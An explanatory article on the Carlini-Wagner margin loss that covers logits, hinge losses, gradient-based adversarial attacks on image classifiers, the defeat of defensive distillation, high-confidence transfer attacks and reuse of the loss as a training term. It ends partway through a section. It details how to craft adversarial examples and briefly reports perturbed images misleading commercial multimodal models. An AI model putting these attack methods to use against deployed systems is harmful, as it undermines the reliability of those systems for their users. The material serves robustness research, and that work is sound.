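# The Carlini-Wagner margin loss and its use as a training term

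## Scores, margins and hinge losses

The Carlini-Wagner margin loss measures how far a classifier is from choosing a particular class. It equals the highest score among the other classes minus the score of that class, and it stops falling once that class leads by a chosen amount. Carlini and Wagner introduced it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) as part of an attack, a method for finding tiny changes to an image that make a neural network mislabel it.

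Minimising the same expression over the network's weights, instead of over the image, trains the network. The expression then belongs to an older family called hinge losses. Researchers have used losses of this form to train image classifiers, reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and reward) and language models, but only some of them borrowed the form from Carlini and Wagner.

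### From logits to cross-entropy

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and picks one class from a fixed list. To do this, a neural network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. Carlini and Wagner write Z_i for the logit of class i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. Exponentiation preserves order, so the most probable class is the one with the largest logit.

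Suppose a classifier gives three classes the logits (2.0, 1.5, −1.0), and the first class is correct. The exponentials are about 7.39, 4.48 and 0.37, their sum is 12.24, and the probabilities are about 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. The classifier is narrowly right. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them. *Softmax Regression*, part of the open online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows that the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The first two logits differ by 0.5, so the first class is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as probable as the second.

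Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example, that probability is about 0.60 and the loss is about 0.50. If the third class were correct, the loss would be about 3.50.

Training means adjusting the network's weights, the numbers inside its layers, until the average loss over many labelled examples is low. Gradient descent does this in small steps. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and each step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class, which in the example gives (−0.40, 0.37, 0.03). A step against this gradient raises the first logit, lowers the second by almost as much and barely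 changes the third. If the logits could be adjusted directly, a step of size 1 would move them to about (2.40, 1.13, −1.03).

### The logit margin and the two-class hinge

The logit margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. For the correct class in the example, it is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. The cross-entropy is also about 0.50, but this is a coincidence. The classifier is right when the correct class has a positive margin and wrong when that margin is negative.

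The third class does not affect the margin here. If its logit rises from −1.0 to 1.4, the margin stays at 0.5, but the probability of the first class drops from 0.60 to 0.46 and the cross-entropy rises to 0.77.

Cross-entropy can also always fall further, even when the decision is already right. Dive into Deep Learning points out that if a linear classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its weights and biases by a constant above 1 multiplies every margin by that constant and lowers the loss without changing any decision. The loss approaches zero as the constant grows. Doubling the example's logits to (4.0, 3.0, −2.0) lowers the loss from 0.50 to about 0.32, while the top class stays the same.

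The hinge loss does stop. With two classes, a single score s is enough, and one can take s = Z_1 − Z_2. Let the label y be +1 when the first class is correct and −1 when the second is. The product y·s is then the logit margin of the correct class, and the hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − y·s).

A margin of −1.5 gives a loss of 2.5, a margin of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.5, and any margin of 1 or more gives a loss of zero. As the margin grows, the loss falls in a straight line until the margin reaches 1 and then stays flat, so its graph looks like a half-open hinge. The hinge loss is best known from support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible gap.

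In terms of the same margin m, two-class cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Its slope shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. At a margin of 3 it is about 5 per cent of its steepest value, and at 6 about 0.25 per cent. The hinge loss has a constant slope up to the threshold and zero slope beyond it. The multi-class hinge can keep this shape if its margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The threshold is 1 in the textbook formula, but other values can be used.

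### Adding a second term to the loss

A regularisation term is a quantity added to the main loss, multiplied by a coefficient λ, to steer training towards one kind of solution. A common example is weight decay, which replaces a loss L with L + (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* illustrates the need for a penalty on the squared norm of the weights with two noisy thermometers side by side. Weights of (1, 1) and (501, −499) both sum to 2, so the two models agree whenever the thermometers do. But the second model magnifies any difference between the readings about 500 times, and may by chance fit a small training sample slightly better. The squared norms are 2 and 500,002, so even a tiny penalty coefficient λ strongly favours the first model.

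In the gradient step, the weight penalty multiplies the weights by (1 − ηλ) before the usual update, where η is the step size. The penalty vanishes when λ = 0, and as λ grows without limit, the weights shrink to zero regardless of the data. A margin loss can replace the weight penalty. The main loss is then cross-entropy, and the second term is λ times a penalty on logit margins below a threshold.

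### Gradient descent on the input

The loss depends on both the input and the weights, so one can fix the weights and differentiate with respect to the input. The gradient then has one entry per pixel, and the sign of each entry shows whether increasing that pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched in this way for what they called adversarial examples, images that look unchanged to a person but that a network misclassifies. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network assign that label to x + r, with every pixel value staying in its legal range. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they instead minimised the sum of the classification loss for the wrong label and a constant times the size of r. Later writers call this a targeted attack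 because the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance; in an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do.

Their experiments on handwritten digits show that the size of a change matters much less than its direction. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixel values from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

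Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a score. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average size m, then shifting every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, for example, the score rises by 10.5, which would be far more than enough to overcome a logit margin of 0.5.

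Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same method to work. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step that changes each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. With ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, it changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that some convolutional networks are vulnerable to small changes in the input before any training. Their theorem covers two-class networks with random weights, a constant number of layers and a smooth activation function. In these networks, a single gradient step on the input flips the decision with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the step has a length of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the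 input and d is the number of values in it. This is essentially the shortest distance that can flip the decision.

The evidence for trained networks is experimental, and some of it is recent. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used slightly perturbed pictures to mislead commercial models that read both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They call visual robustness "largely unsolved".

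### The Carlini-Wagner loss

Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum of Szegedy and colleagues, the size of the change plus a constant times a loss, and looked for a better loss to put in it. For a target class t, the one they settled on after comparing seven candidates is

max( (max over i other than t of Z_i) − Z_t, −κ ).

In this loss, Z_i is the logit of class i on the altered image. "Max over i other than t" picks the highest logit among all the classes except the target, t. Subtracting Z_t gives the amount by which the target trails. This amount is positive while another class leads, zero at a tie and negative once the target leads, so it is the target's logit margin with the sign reversed. The outer max takes the larger of this amount and −κ, so the loss can never fall below −κ. The threshold κ (kappa) is zero or more, and Carlini and Wagner call it confidence.

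Suppose an attacker starts from an image with logits (2.0, 1.5, −1.0) and wants the network to choose the second class. The first class has the highest logit among the others, so the loss is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. (If the target were the third class, the loss would be 3.0.) After some steps the altered image has logits (1.6, 1.9, −1.0), and the difference is −0.3. With κ = 0 the loss is now 0 and flat, so the optimiser only makes the change to the image smaller. With κ = 1 the loss is −0.3 and keeps falling until the second class leads by 1.0. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they wanted the closest adversarial example. A larger κ favours an image that the network misclassifies by a wider margin.

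### Logit margin and distance to the boundary

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that researchers use "margin", often confusingly, for gaps between output scores, distances in input space and distances inside a network's hidden layers. The Carlini-Wagner loss works on output scores, but an attacker has to overcome the input-space margin, which is the size of the smallest change to an input, measured in a stated norm, that changes the predicted class. The L2 norm gives ordinary Euclidean distance, and the L∞ norm gives the largest change to any single pixel. *MMA Training* (2018) calls the smallest such change the "shortest successful perturbation".

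*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) defines the decision boundary of a class as the set of inputs at which its logit margin is zero, and the input-space margin of a correctly classified input as the distance from that input to the boundary. The two margins therefore reach zero together, but away from zero their sizes can be unrelated.

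Two classifiers can have different logit margins at a point that is equally far from their decision boundaries. Suppose classifier A gives class 1 the logit x₁ + 2x₂, classifier B gives it 2x₁ + 4x₂, and both give class 2 the logit 0. Both change their decision on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 0 and classify every point in the plane the same way. At the point (1, 1), the logit margin is 3 for A and 6 for B. The distance to the line is the logit margin divided by the length of the weight vector, as lecture slides from Pomona College (2025) work out for these same weights. This distance is about 1.34 for both classifiers, so an attacker has to move the point equally far to reach either boundary.

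Rescaling the weights by a suitable factor, not only two, can make the raw margin equal to any positive constant, according to University of Washington lecture notes on support vector machines. A threshold κ therefore means little unless one knows the scale of the logits. Cross-entropy is lower for B (0.002 against 0.049), but the weight decay penalty is lower for A, whose squared norm is 5 against 20.

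Deep networks have no such simple formula for the distance. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo et al., 2024) describes the exact input-space margin as intractable in general. The usual substitute is to run an attack and measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example it finds. This distance can overestimate the true margin but never underestimate it.

They then tested whether the logit margin, which takes one pass through the network to compute, could be used in place of that distance. They used models trained to resist attack, most from a public collection and a few of their own, on two standard sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In most of these models the two margins ranked the test images similarly, with rank correlations of up to 0.86, but in two models the correlation was clearly weaker. So within a single robustly trained network, the logit margin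 is often a decent guide to which inputs are fragile. Because the study compared rankings in models that were already trained, it doesn't show whether increasing logit margins during training would also increase the distances.

When Carlini and Wagner minimise their expression, the weights stay fixed, so only changes to the image can give the target class a lead. In training, t is the correct class, the images stay fixed, and the minimisation is over the weights. Each step changes the network's scores on every input, and it can produce a lead by moving the boundary or merely by scaling up the scores, as B does to A. The question is what changes besides the scores when an expression for finding adversarial examples is used for training.

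## How Carlini and Wagner arrived at the loss

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) used its attack to measure how robust networks are. In a 2017 conference talk, Carlini and Wagner named two ways to evaluate a network's robustness, proving it or demonstrating an attack. A weak attack makes a fragile network look robust, so they compared losses by how often the search found an adversarial example and how close those examples were to the original image.

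### Distance plus c times f

Carlini and Wagner started from the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed. For an image x, a target class t and a change δ, it reads

minimise D(x, x + δ), subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

D is a distance, C(x + δ) is the class that the network picks, and the last condition keeps each of the n pixel values between 0 and 1. Gradient descent can do nothing with the condition on the class, because the label stays constant almost everywhere and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network picks t, and moved it into the quantity to minimise:

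minimise D(x, x + δ) + c·f(x + δ), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

The positive constant c sets how much the distance can grow in exchange for a given drop in f. Carlini and Wagner state that some value of c makes the two problems share a solution, but finding that value is difficult in practice. Carlini and Wagner (2017) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that if c is too small, the distance term dominates and the label never changes. If c is too large, f dominates and the adversarial example ends up far from the original.

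Carlini and Wagner took the smallest c for which the search ends with f at or below zero. They tested this rule on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With the f they eventually preferred, values of c below 0.1 rarely produced an adversarial example, while values above 1 always did but at a greater distance. In 70 per cent of cases, the rule gave a distance within 5 per cent of the best achievable with any c, and in 98 per cent of cases it was within 30 per cent.

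No single c suits every image, so the attack has to repeat the search for c on each one, which is a large part of why it is slow. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) ran the finished attack on MNIST and found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

### Seven candidates

Carlini and Wagner tried seven functions for f. In the table, F_i is the softmax probability of class i, Z_i is its logit, loss_t is the cross-entropy for the target class t, and each max runs over all classes except t. The notation (u)⁺ means max(u, 0), and softplus(u) = ln(1 + eᵘ) is a smooth version of it.

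| Function | Formula as printed | Mean L2 change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 − loss_t | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2 | (max F_i − F_t)⁺ | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3 | softplus(max F_i − F_t) − ln 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4 | (0.5 − F_t)⁺ | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5 | −ln(2F_t − 2) | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6 | (max Z_i − Z_t)⁺ | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7 | softplus(max Z_i − Z_t) − ln 2 | 3.53 | 100% |

As printed, f1 has the wrong sign and f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so neither meets the paper's condition on f. The function f4 meets half of it. A target probability of at least 0.5 guarantees that the target is the most likely class, but the target can also be the most likely class at 0.40 if the other classes have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25. In that case f4 is 0.1, while the condition requires it to be at most 0.

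Comparing f2 and f6 is informative because they apply the same formula, f2 to probabilities and f6 to logits. For an image with logits (2.0, 1.5, −1.0) and the second class as target, f2 is 0.24 and f6 is 0.5. f2 failed on more than half the images and f6 on none, a difference that can't be predicted from these two values.

The test used 1,000 random MNIST instances. (CIFAR-10 put the functions in the same order.) For each instance, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 steps of binary search over c, and for each c they ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. They also crossed the seven functions with three ways of keeping pixels in range:

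- Projected gradient descent clips every pixel back into range after each step. This can disturb optimisers such as Adam, which carry momentum from one step to the next.
- Clipped gradient descent lets the variable roam and clips only the copy that goes into f. A pixel that drifts far out of range then sits on a flat stretch, where no gradient leads it back.
- A change of variables writes each altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is, and optimises w instead.

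The table gives the results for the change of variables, with the target class drawn at random from the wrong classes. The mean distances cover successful attacks only, so the lower mean for f2 does not show that f2 did better than f6. It averaged 3.22 over the 44 per cent of cases where it succeeded, while f6 averaged 3.47 over all cases. The gap in success rates widened when Carlini and Wagner attacked every wrong class and kept the hardest. f2 then succeeded in 18 per cent of cases, while f6 still succeeded every time, with a mean distance of 6.03 against 7.76 for f1.

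A good choice of f mattered more than how the pixel limits were handled. Projected gradient descent raised the success rate of f2 with random targets to 74 per cent, but it also raised the mean distance to 15.06. For f6 it made almost no difference (3.41 instead of 3.47).

The case against margins on probabilities is strong. The case against cross-entropy (f1) is weaker than the paper's text implies. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst performer of the seven, but it never failed, and its examples lay about 25 per cent further away than those of f6. The result for f5 is also puzzling. The natural repair of its formula is −ln(2F_t), which equals the cross-entropy for the target minus a constant and so has exactly the same gradient. If f1 was also ordinary cross-entropy for the target, the two should have scored nearly alike. But f1 scored 4.35 and f5 scored 3.58, so the code for at least one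 of them probably used a different formula.

Details of this kind can change the outcome of a comparison between attacks. *AttackBench* (2024) ran 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks against nine networks, and no implementation always found the closest known adversarial example. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a summary of that benchmark, reports that one attack scored 90.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26 per cent in another.

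### Why a fixed c fails on probabilities

Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to how the gradient of f changes during the search. They moved in a straight line from an original image to its adversarial example and recorded the target's logit along the way. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at the start and steep around the decision boundary.

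In a two-class example where the target trails by 14 logits, raising its logit by a small amount raises its probability by only about 0.0000008 times that amount. The factor is about 0.0009 when the target trails by 7 and 0.25 at a tie, which is some 300,000 times larger than at 14. For the logit margin, the factor is 1 at all three points.

If a fixed c multiplies each function f, the image moves only when c times the slope of f exceeds the slope of the distance term, so c must be larger than 1 divided by the slope of f. For a loss on probabilities, c must be about a million. Near the boundary, the same c makes f outweigh the distance term by a factor of hundreds of thousands, and the optimiser moves in whichever direction lowers f fastest, however far that takes the image. A smaller c would work well near the boundary, but the search would never reach it.

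Carlini and Wagner's measurements are consistent with this explanation. They let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, and the average c chosen for f4 was 10⁶. For f1, they report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

This convincingly explains why f2, f3 and f4 failed so often, but it does not fit ordinary cross-entropy for the target class. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is F_t − 1, which is close to its full size when F_t is near zero. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) worked this out for each stage of an attack in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*. While another class r holds nearly all the probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy is approximately the gradient of Z_r minus the gradient of Z_t. The logit margin loss has that same gradient, so the two losses initially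 change the image in nearly the same way. They differ later because the cross-entropy gradient approaches zero as the target's probability approaches 1.

In their experiment on 1,000 ImageNet images, Ozbulak and colleagues made every step the same size for every loss. Cross-entropy then changed the label after 55 steps on average, compared with 95 for the Carlini-Wagner loss with κ = 20, and it needed the smallest L2 change of the losses they tried. However, cross-entropy could not push the target's logit beyond a certain level.

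Rony and colleagues removed c. Their attack follows the cross-entropy gradient, rescaled to unit length, and keeps the altered image on a sphere around the original. The sphere shrinks when the current image fools the network and grows when it does not. On MNIST, this attack came within 5 per cent of the Carlini-Wagner distance after 100 gradient computations, compared with about 54,000 for the original attack. On ImageNet, its mean change after 300 steps was 0.37, smaller than the original's 0.47. Much of the logit margin's advantage in 2016 therefore came from its use in a weighted sum with one constant for the whole search. The margin keeps a steady slope in that sum, which cross-entropy does not need if the method controls the step size in some other way.

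### From f6 to the final loss

The first version of the paper gave a different reason for preferring f6, which explains why part of the loss is flat. That version compared untargeted attacks. With cross-entropy, such an attack minimises ln F_s, the log-probability of the correct class s, which has no lower limit. Even after the network misclassifies the image, the optimiser can keep lowering the loss by moving the image further from the original. Carlini and Wagner describe the results as "very strong, but very distant, adversarial examples". With the change of variables, the mean distance was 2.03 for cross-entropy and 1.11 for f6.

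The floor in f6 prevents this, because f6 stays at zero once the target logit reaches the largest other logit. Carlini and Wagner replaced the floor of 0 with −κ in the final loss, so f6 is the final loss with κ = 0.

In the *l0 attack* file of Carlini and Wagner's published code, the loss for a targeted attack is max(0, other − real + 0.01), where "real" is the target's score and "other" is the highest score among the remaining classes. This loss reaches zero only when the target leads by at least 0.01. It equals the final loss with κ = 0.01, plus a constant 0.01. Adding κ to the final loss in the same way turns it into a multi-class hinge.

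The finished L2 attack minimises, over w,

‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖² + c·f(½(tanh(w) + 1)),

starting from several random points near the original image to avoid poor local minima. Carlini and Wagner reused the same f in two further attacks. One minimises the number of altered pixels, known as the L0 distance. It runs the L2 attack repeatedly, and after each run it freezes the pixel whose change contributed least to lowering f. The other minimises the L∞ distance. Penalising the largest change directly made the optimiser swing back and forth between pixels, so they penalised every change above a limit τ and lowered τ step by step.

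With κ = 0, all three attacks succeeded on every image tested from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The L0 and L2 attacks found adversarial examples two to ten times closer to the original images than the best earlier attacks did.

### Defensive distillation

The new attacks mainly targeted defensive distillation, a defence that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had proposed shortly before. In their tests, the defence had cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

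The defence uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before exponentiating. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as T = 100. The teacher then labels the training images with its probabilities at that temperature. A handwritten 7 might get 80 per cent for "7" and 20 per cent for "1". The defender trains a second network of the same size on these soft labels at the same temperature, then uses the second network at T = 1.

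The last step stops the older attacks. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to produce confident probabilities. Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The mean L1 norm of the logits, the sum of their absolute values, was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. At T = 1 the softmax no longer scales these logits down, so it becomes almost a hard maximum.

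Multiplying the earlier logits (2.0, 1.5, −1.0) by 100 reduces the probability of the second class from 0.37 to about 2 × 10⁻²², and that of the third to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which a 32-bit number can only store as zero. The gradients of these probabilities shrink in the same way, so they give no usable direction to an attack that relies on them.

The logit margin still works after distillation because it never passes through the softmax. In the example, f6 for the second class grows from 0.5 to 50. Its gradient becomes 100 times larger but keeps its direction, and dividing c by 100 restores the original problem exactly. The attack already searches for c, so the larger logits hinder it very little. A real distilled network's logits are not an exact multiple of an ordinary network's, but the argument does not depend on that. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, also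 attributes the attack's resistance to distillation to its use of logits.

One version of Papernot's earlier attack also used logits, but it failed too. It altered a few pixels at a time, choosing those that raised the target's logit while lowering the sum of all the others. Suppose changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and an unlikely class's logit by 15. The attack would reject this pixel, even though the unlikely class's logit would still be far below the largest. Larger logits made such mistakes more damaging. The Carlini-Wagner loss avoids them by comparing the target's logit only with the largest of the others.

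Carlini and Wagner also repaired the older attack easily. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, applied the attack to the softmax output, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Its success rate against the distilled network rose from 0.45 per cent to 96.4 per cent, altering 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the repaired attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time and altered 45 pixels, so distillation had not made the digits any harder to attack. This is a clear case of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples exist. Dividing by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, however, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

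Carlini and Wagner's three attacks succeeded on every image against distilled networks, and they concluded that distillation "added almost no value". The success rates support this, but it is a little harsh because the attacks needed larger changes to fool distilled networks. With random targets, the mean L2 change was about 25 per cent larger than for undistilled networks on MNIST, and it rose from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

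Raising the temperature gave no protection. In the original work on distillation, the attack's success rate had dropped from 91 per cent at T = 1 to 24 per cent at T = 5 and 0.5 per cent at T = 100. But when Carlini and Wagner varied T over the same range on MNIST, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the mean distance to an adversarial example.

### High-confidence examples and transfer

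None of these results needed a positive κ. Carlini and Wagner introduced this threshold for transfer attacks, which work because an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even when the two were trained on different data. An attacker who gets no useful gradients from a defended network can therefore create adversarial images on an undefended one and use them against the defended one. An example that only just crosses the first network's decision boundary may not cross the second's. A larger κ pushes the example further past the first boundary, but also changes the image more.

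To test this, Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on MNIST, each on half of the training data, then made adversarial examples for one and tried them on the other. As they raised κ from 0 to 40, the share of examples that transferred rose linearly until κ reached 20, then stayed near 100 per cent. Examples from an ordinary network also transferred to a defensively distilled one, but the share reached 100 per cent only at κ = 40.

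A lead of 20 logits makes the target about 485 million times as probable as its runner-up. In a two-class network, the target's probability would then be so close to 1 that a 32-bit floating-point number would round it to 1. Such a lead would be hard to require with a threshold on probabilities, but on logits it only takes a larger threshold. The values 20 and 40 are specific to these networks, though, because κ is measured in units of the first network's logits.

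Based on this experiment, Carlini and Wagner advised anyone proposing a defence to make high-confidence examples on an unprotected network and show that they fail to transfer to the protected one. In 2017 they ran a similar test on ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Six were much less effective against high-confidence examples than their inventors had believed, even though the attacker in this test did not know that a detector was in place.

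## Rewriting the attack loss as a training term

Let y be the correct class of a training image, and let m be the runner-up's logit minus the logit of y, which is negative when the classifier is right. With y in place of the attacker's target, the Carlini-Wagner loss is max(m, −κ). Adding κ to both arguments of a maximum raises the maximum by κ, so one can add κ inside and subtract it again outside:

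max(m, −κ) = max(0, κ + m) − κ.

The first term on the right is a hinge loss with threshold κ. The final −κ does not depend on the weights, so it changes neither the gradient nor the weights that minimise the loss. The hinge loss is always κ higher than the attack loss, so its lowest value is 0 instead of −κ.

Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, had trained support vector machines with this hinge fifteen years before the attack. Most earlier methods split a problem with many classes into several two-class problems. Crammer and Singer generalised the margin instead, and trained one predictor for all the classes directly. Their loss is

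max(0, 1 + (max over i other than y of Z_i) − Z_y).

The Crammer-Singer loss is zero once every other score is at least 1 below the correct one (*Consistency vs. Realizable H-Consistency*, 2013). This is the hinge above with κ = 1, and Berrada, Zisserman and Kumar (2018) note in *Smooth Loss Functions for Deep Top-k Classification* that any positive number can replace the 1. Minimising the Carlini-Wagner expression over the weights, using the true label, is therefore the same as training with the Crammer-Singer loss.

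Carlini and Wagner usually ran their attack with the threshold κ = 0, but in training κ has to be positive. With κ = 0, a network that gives every class the same logit has m = 0 on every example, so this trivial solution has zero loss.

The attack searches for a new constant c for each image, but training usually has to use one coefficient λ for all examples. The constant slope of the hinge helps because the loss gradient with respect to the logits then has the same size for every example below the threshold.

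### Signs for attacking and for training

The same expression can raise a score or lower it, and the sign is easy to get wrong. The table covers four uses. The last is for language models, which give a logit to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, so tokens take the place of classes. To help with checking code, the right-hand column gives the loss for the logits (2.0, 1.5, −1.0) with κ = 1.

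| Use | Minimise over | Loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack towards class t | the image | max((max over i ≠ t of Z_i) − Z_t, −κ) | 0.5 for the second class |
| Untargeted attack away from class y | the image | max(Z_y − (max over i ≠ y of Z_i), −κ) | 0.5 for the first class |
| Training class y to win | the weights | max(0, κ + (max over i ≠ y of Z_i) − Z_y) | 0.5 for the first class |
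| Training token u to lose | the weights | max(0, κ + Z_u − (max over i ≠ u of Z_i)) | 1.5 for the first token |

A class must outscore every other class to win, but an unwanted token loses as soon as one other token outscores it. The gradient for making the unwanted token lose lowers its score and raises the score of the current runner-up, whether or not the runner-up makes sense in the sentence.

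A sign error can also go unnoticed. If a programmer swaps the two logits in the training loss, the network learns to misclassify. The loss still falls towards zero, as it would in a correct run, but the accuracy shows the mistake.

### The gradients on three logits

Consider again the logits (2.0, 1.5, −1.0), with the first class correct and κ = 1. The hinge loss falls one for one as the first logit rises, rises one for one with the second, and does not depend on the third. Its gradient is therefore (−1, 1, 0), while the cross-entropy gradient is about (−0.40, 0.37, 0.03). If the logits could be adjusted directly, one gradient descent step with learning rate 1 would widen the first logit's lead over the second from 0.5 to 2.5 with the hinge and to about 1.26 with cross-entropy.

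If the first logit rises to 3.0, the lead is 1.5, which is past the threshold, so the hinge gradient is zero in all three entries. The cross-entropy gradient falls by roughly half, to about (−0.19, 0.18, 0.01).

The two losses differ much less on examples that the classifier gets badly wrong. If the third class were the correct one for the original logits, the hinge gradient would be (1, 0, −1) and the cross-entropy gradient would be (0.60, 0.37, −0.97). Both losses push the correct logit up almost equally hard, but cross-entropy splits the downward push between the other two logits.

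### What the flat region buys and costs

Small gradients add up when most examples are already classified correctly. Suppose a two-class training set has 990 examples with a margin of 3 and 10 with a margin of −1. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of about 0.047 for each of the 990 and 0.73 for each of the 10. The totals are about 47 and 7, so nearly seven-eighths comes from examples that are already correct. With a hinge at κ = 1, all of the gradient comes from the 10 misclassified examples. This is useful if those examples are hard but correctly labelled. If their labels are wrong, every update fits the model to labelling mistakes, at least until the margins of other examples drop below κ and those examples contribute gradients too.

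The flat region also means that the hinge reaches its minimum at finite weights if the network can give every training example a lead of κ. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that when a linear classifier can separate the data perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy makes the weights grow without limit while the loss approaches zero. In an experiment with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the norm of the last layer's weights kept growing roughly logarithmically. After a while the loss on held-out images began to rise, though the error rate on them still fell slowly.

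In the linear case, a hinge loss without weight decay stops changing the weights once they clear the threshold, and these weights may not leave a wide gap between the classes. Support vector machines avoid this by also penalising the squared weights. Under cross-entropy, the weights keep growing, and their direction approaches that of the multi-class support vector machine, which leaves the widest gap.

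Kesidis, Miller and Xiang (2019) ran an experiment without the floor that shows what the floor contributes. In *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, they set out to give every training example a margin of at least μ. They minimised the runner-up's score plus μ minus the correct score, summed over all examples. If some examples still fell short after a round of training, the method would give them more weight and train again.

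Without a maximum around it, μ is only an added constant, so it has no effect on the gradient. It matters only if some example misses the margin and is given more weight. That never happened when Kesidis and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. Every training image met the required margin in the first round, both for μ = 50 and for μ = 150. The two runs therefore minimised the same function, and the difference between their test accuracies, 85.49 and 85.37 per cent, is no larger than chance would explain. A training loss on margins, with or without a floor, does not guarantee large margins on new images, and many test images had margins below μ even though all the training images were above it.

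Another drawback of the hinge is that each example still short of the target margin sends a gradient through only two logits. Even with a thousand classes, it pushes down only one competing logit at a time. In the worked example, the third logit could rise from −1.0 to 1.4, just behind the runner-up, and the gradient would stay at (−1, 1, 0). Once it passed 1.5, training would push down the third logit instead of the second.

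### Logits or probabilities

The margin can compare logits or softmax probabilities. Logits are the better default because a margin on probabilities has almost no gradient when the desired class is far behind, and in training those are the examples that most need correcting. The same problem decided the 2016 comparison of attacks in favor of logits. Probabilities have a fixed scale, so a threshold of 0.2 means the same in every network, but the margin can never exceed 1.

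Some related evidence comes from *Label Distributionally Robust Losses for Multi-class Classification*, in which Zhu, Ying and Yang (2021) ranked 15 training losses on seven datasets, each with its original labels and with six kinds of artificial label noise. The mean absolute error, which falls linearly as the probability of the labelled class rises, came last with an average rank of 14.49, although in theory it tolerates wrong labels well. Zhu and colleagues point to earlier findings that it trains slowly, which a vanishing slope would cause.

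### One competitor or all of them

Weston and Watkins (1999), in *Support Vector Machines for Multi-Class Pattern Recognition*, had penalised every competitor before Crammer and Singer singled out the strongest. In the notation used here, their loss is

sum over i other than y of max(0, κ + Z_i − Z_y).

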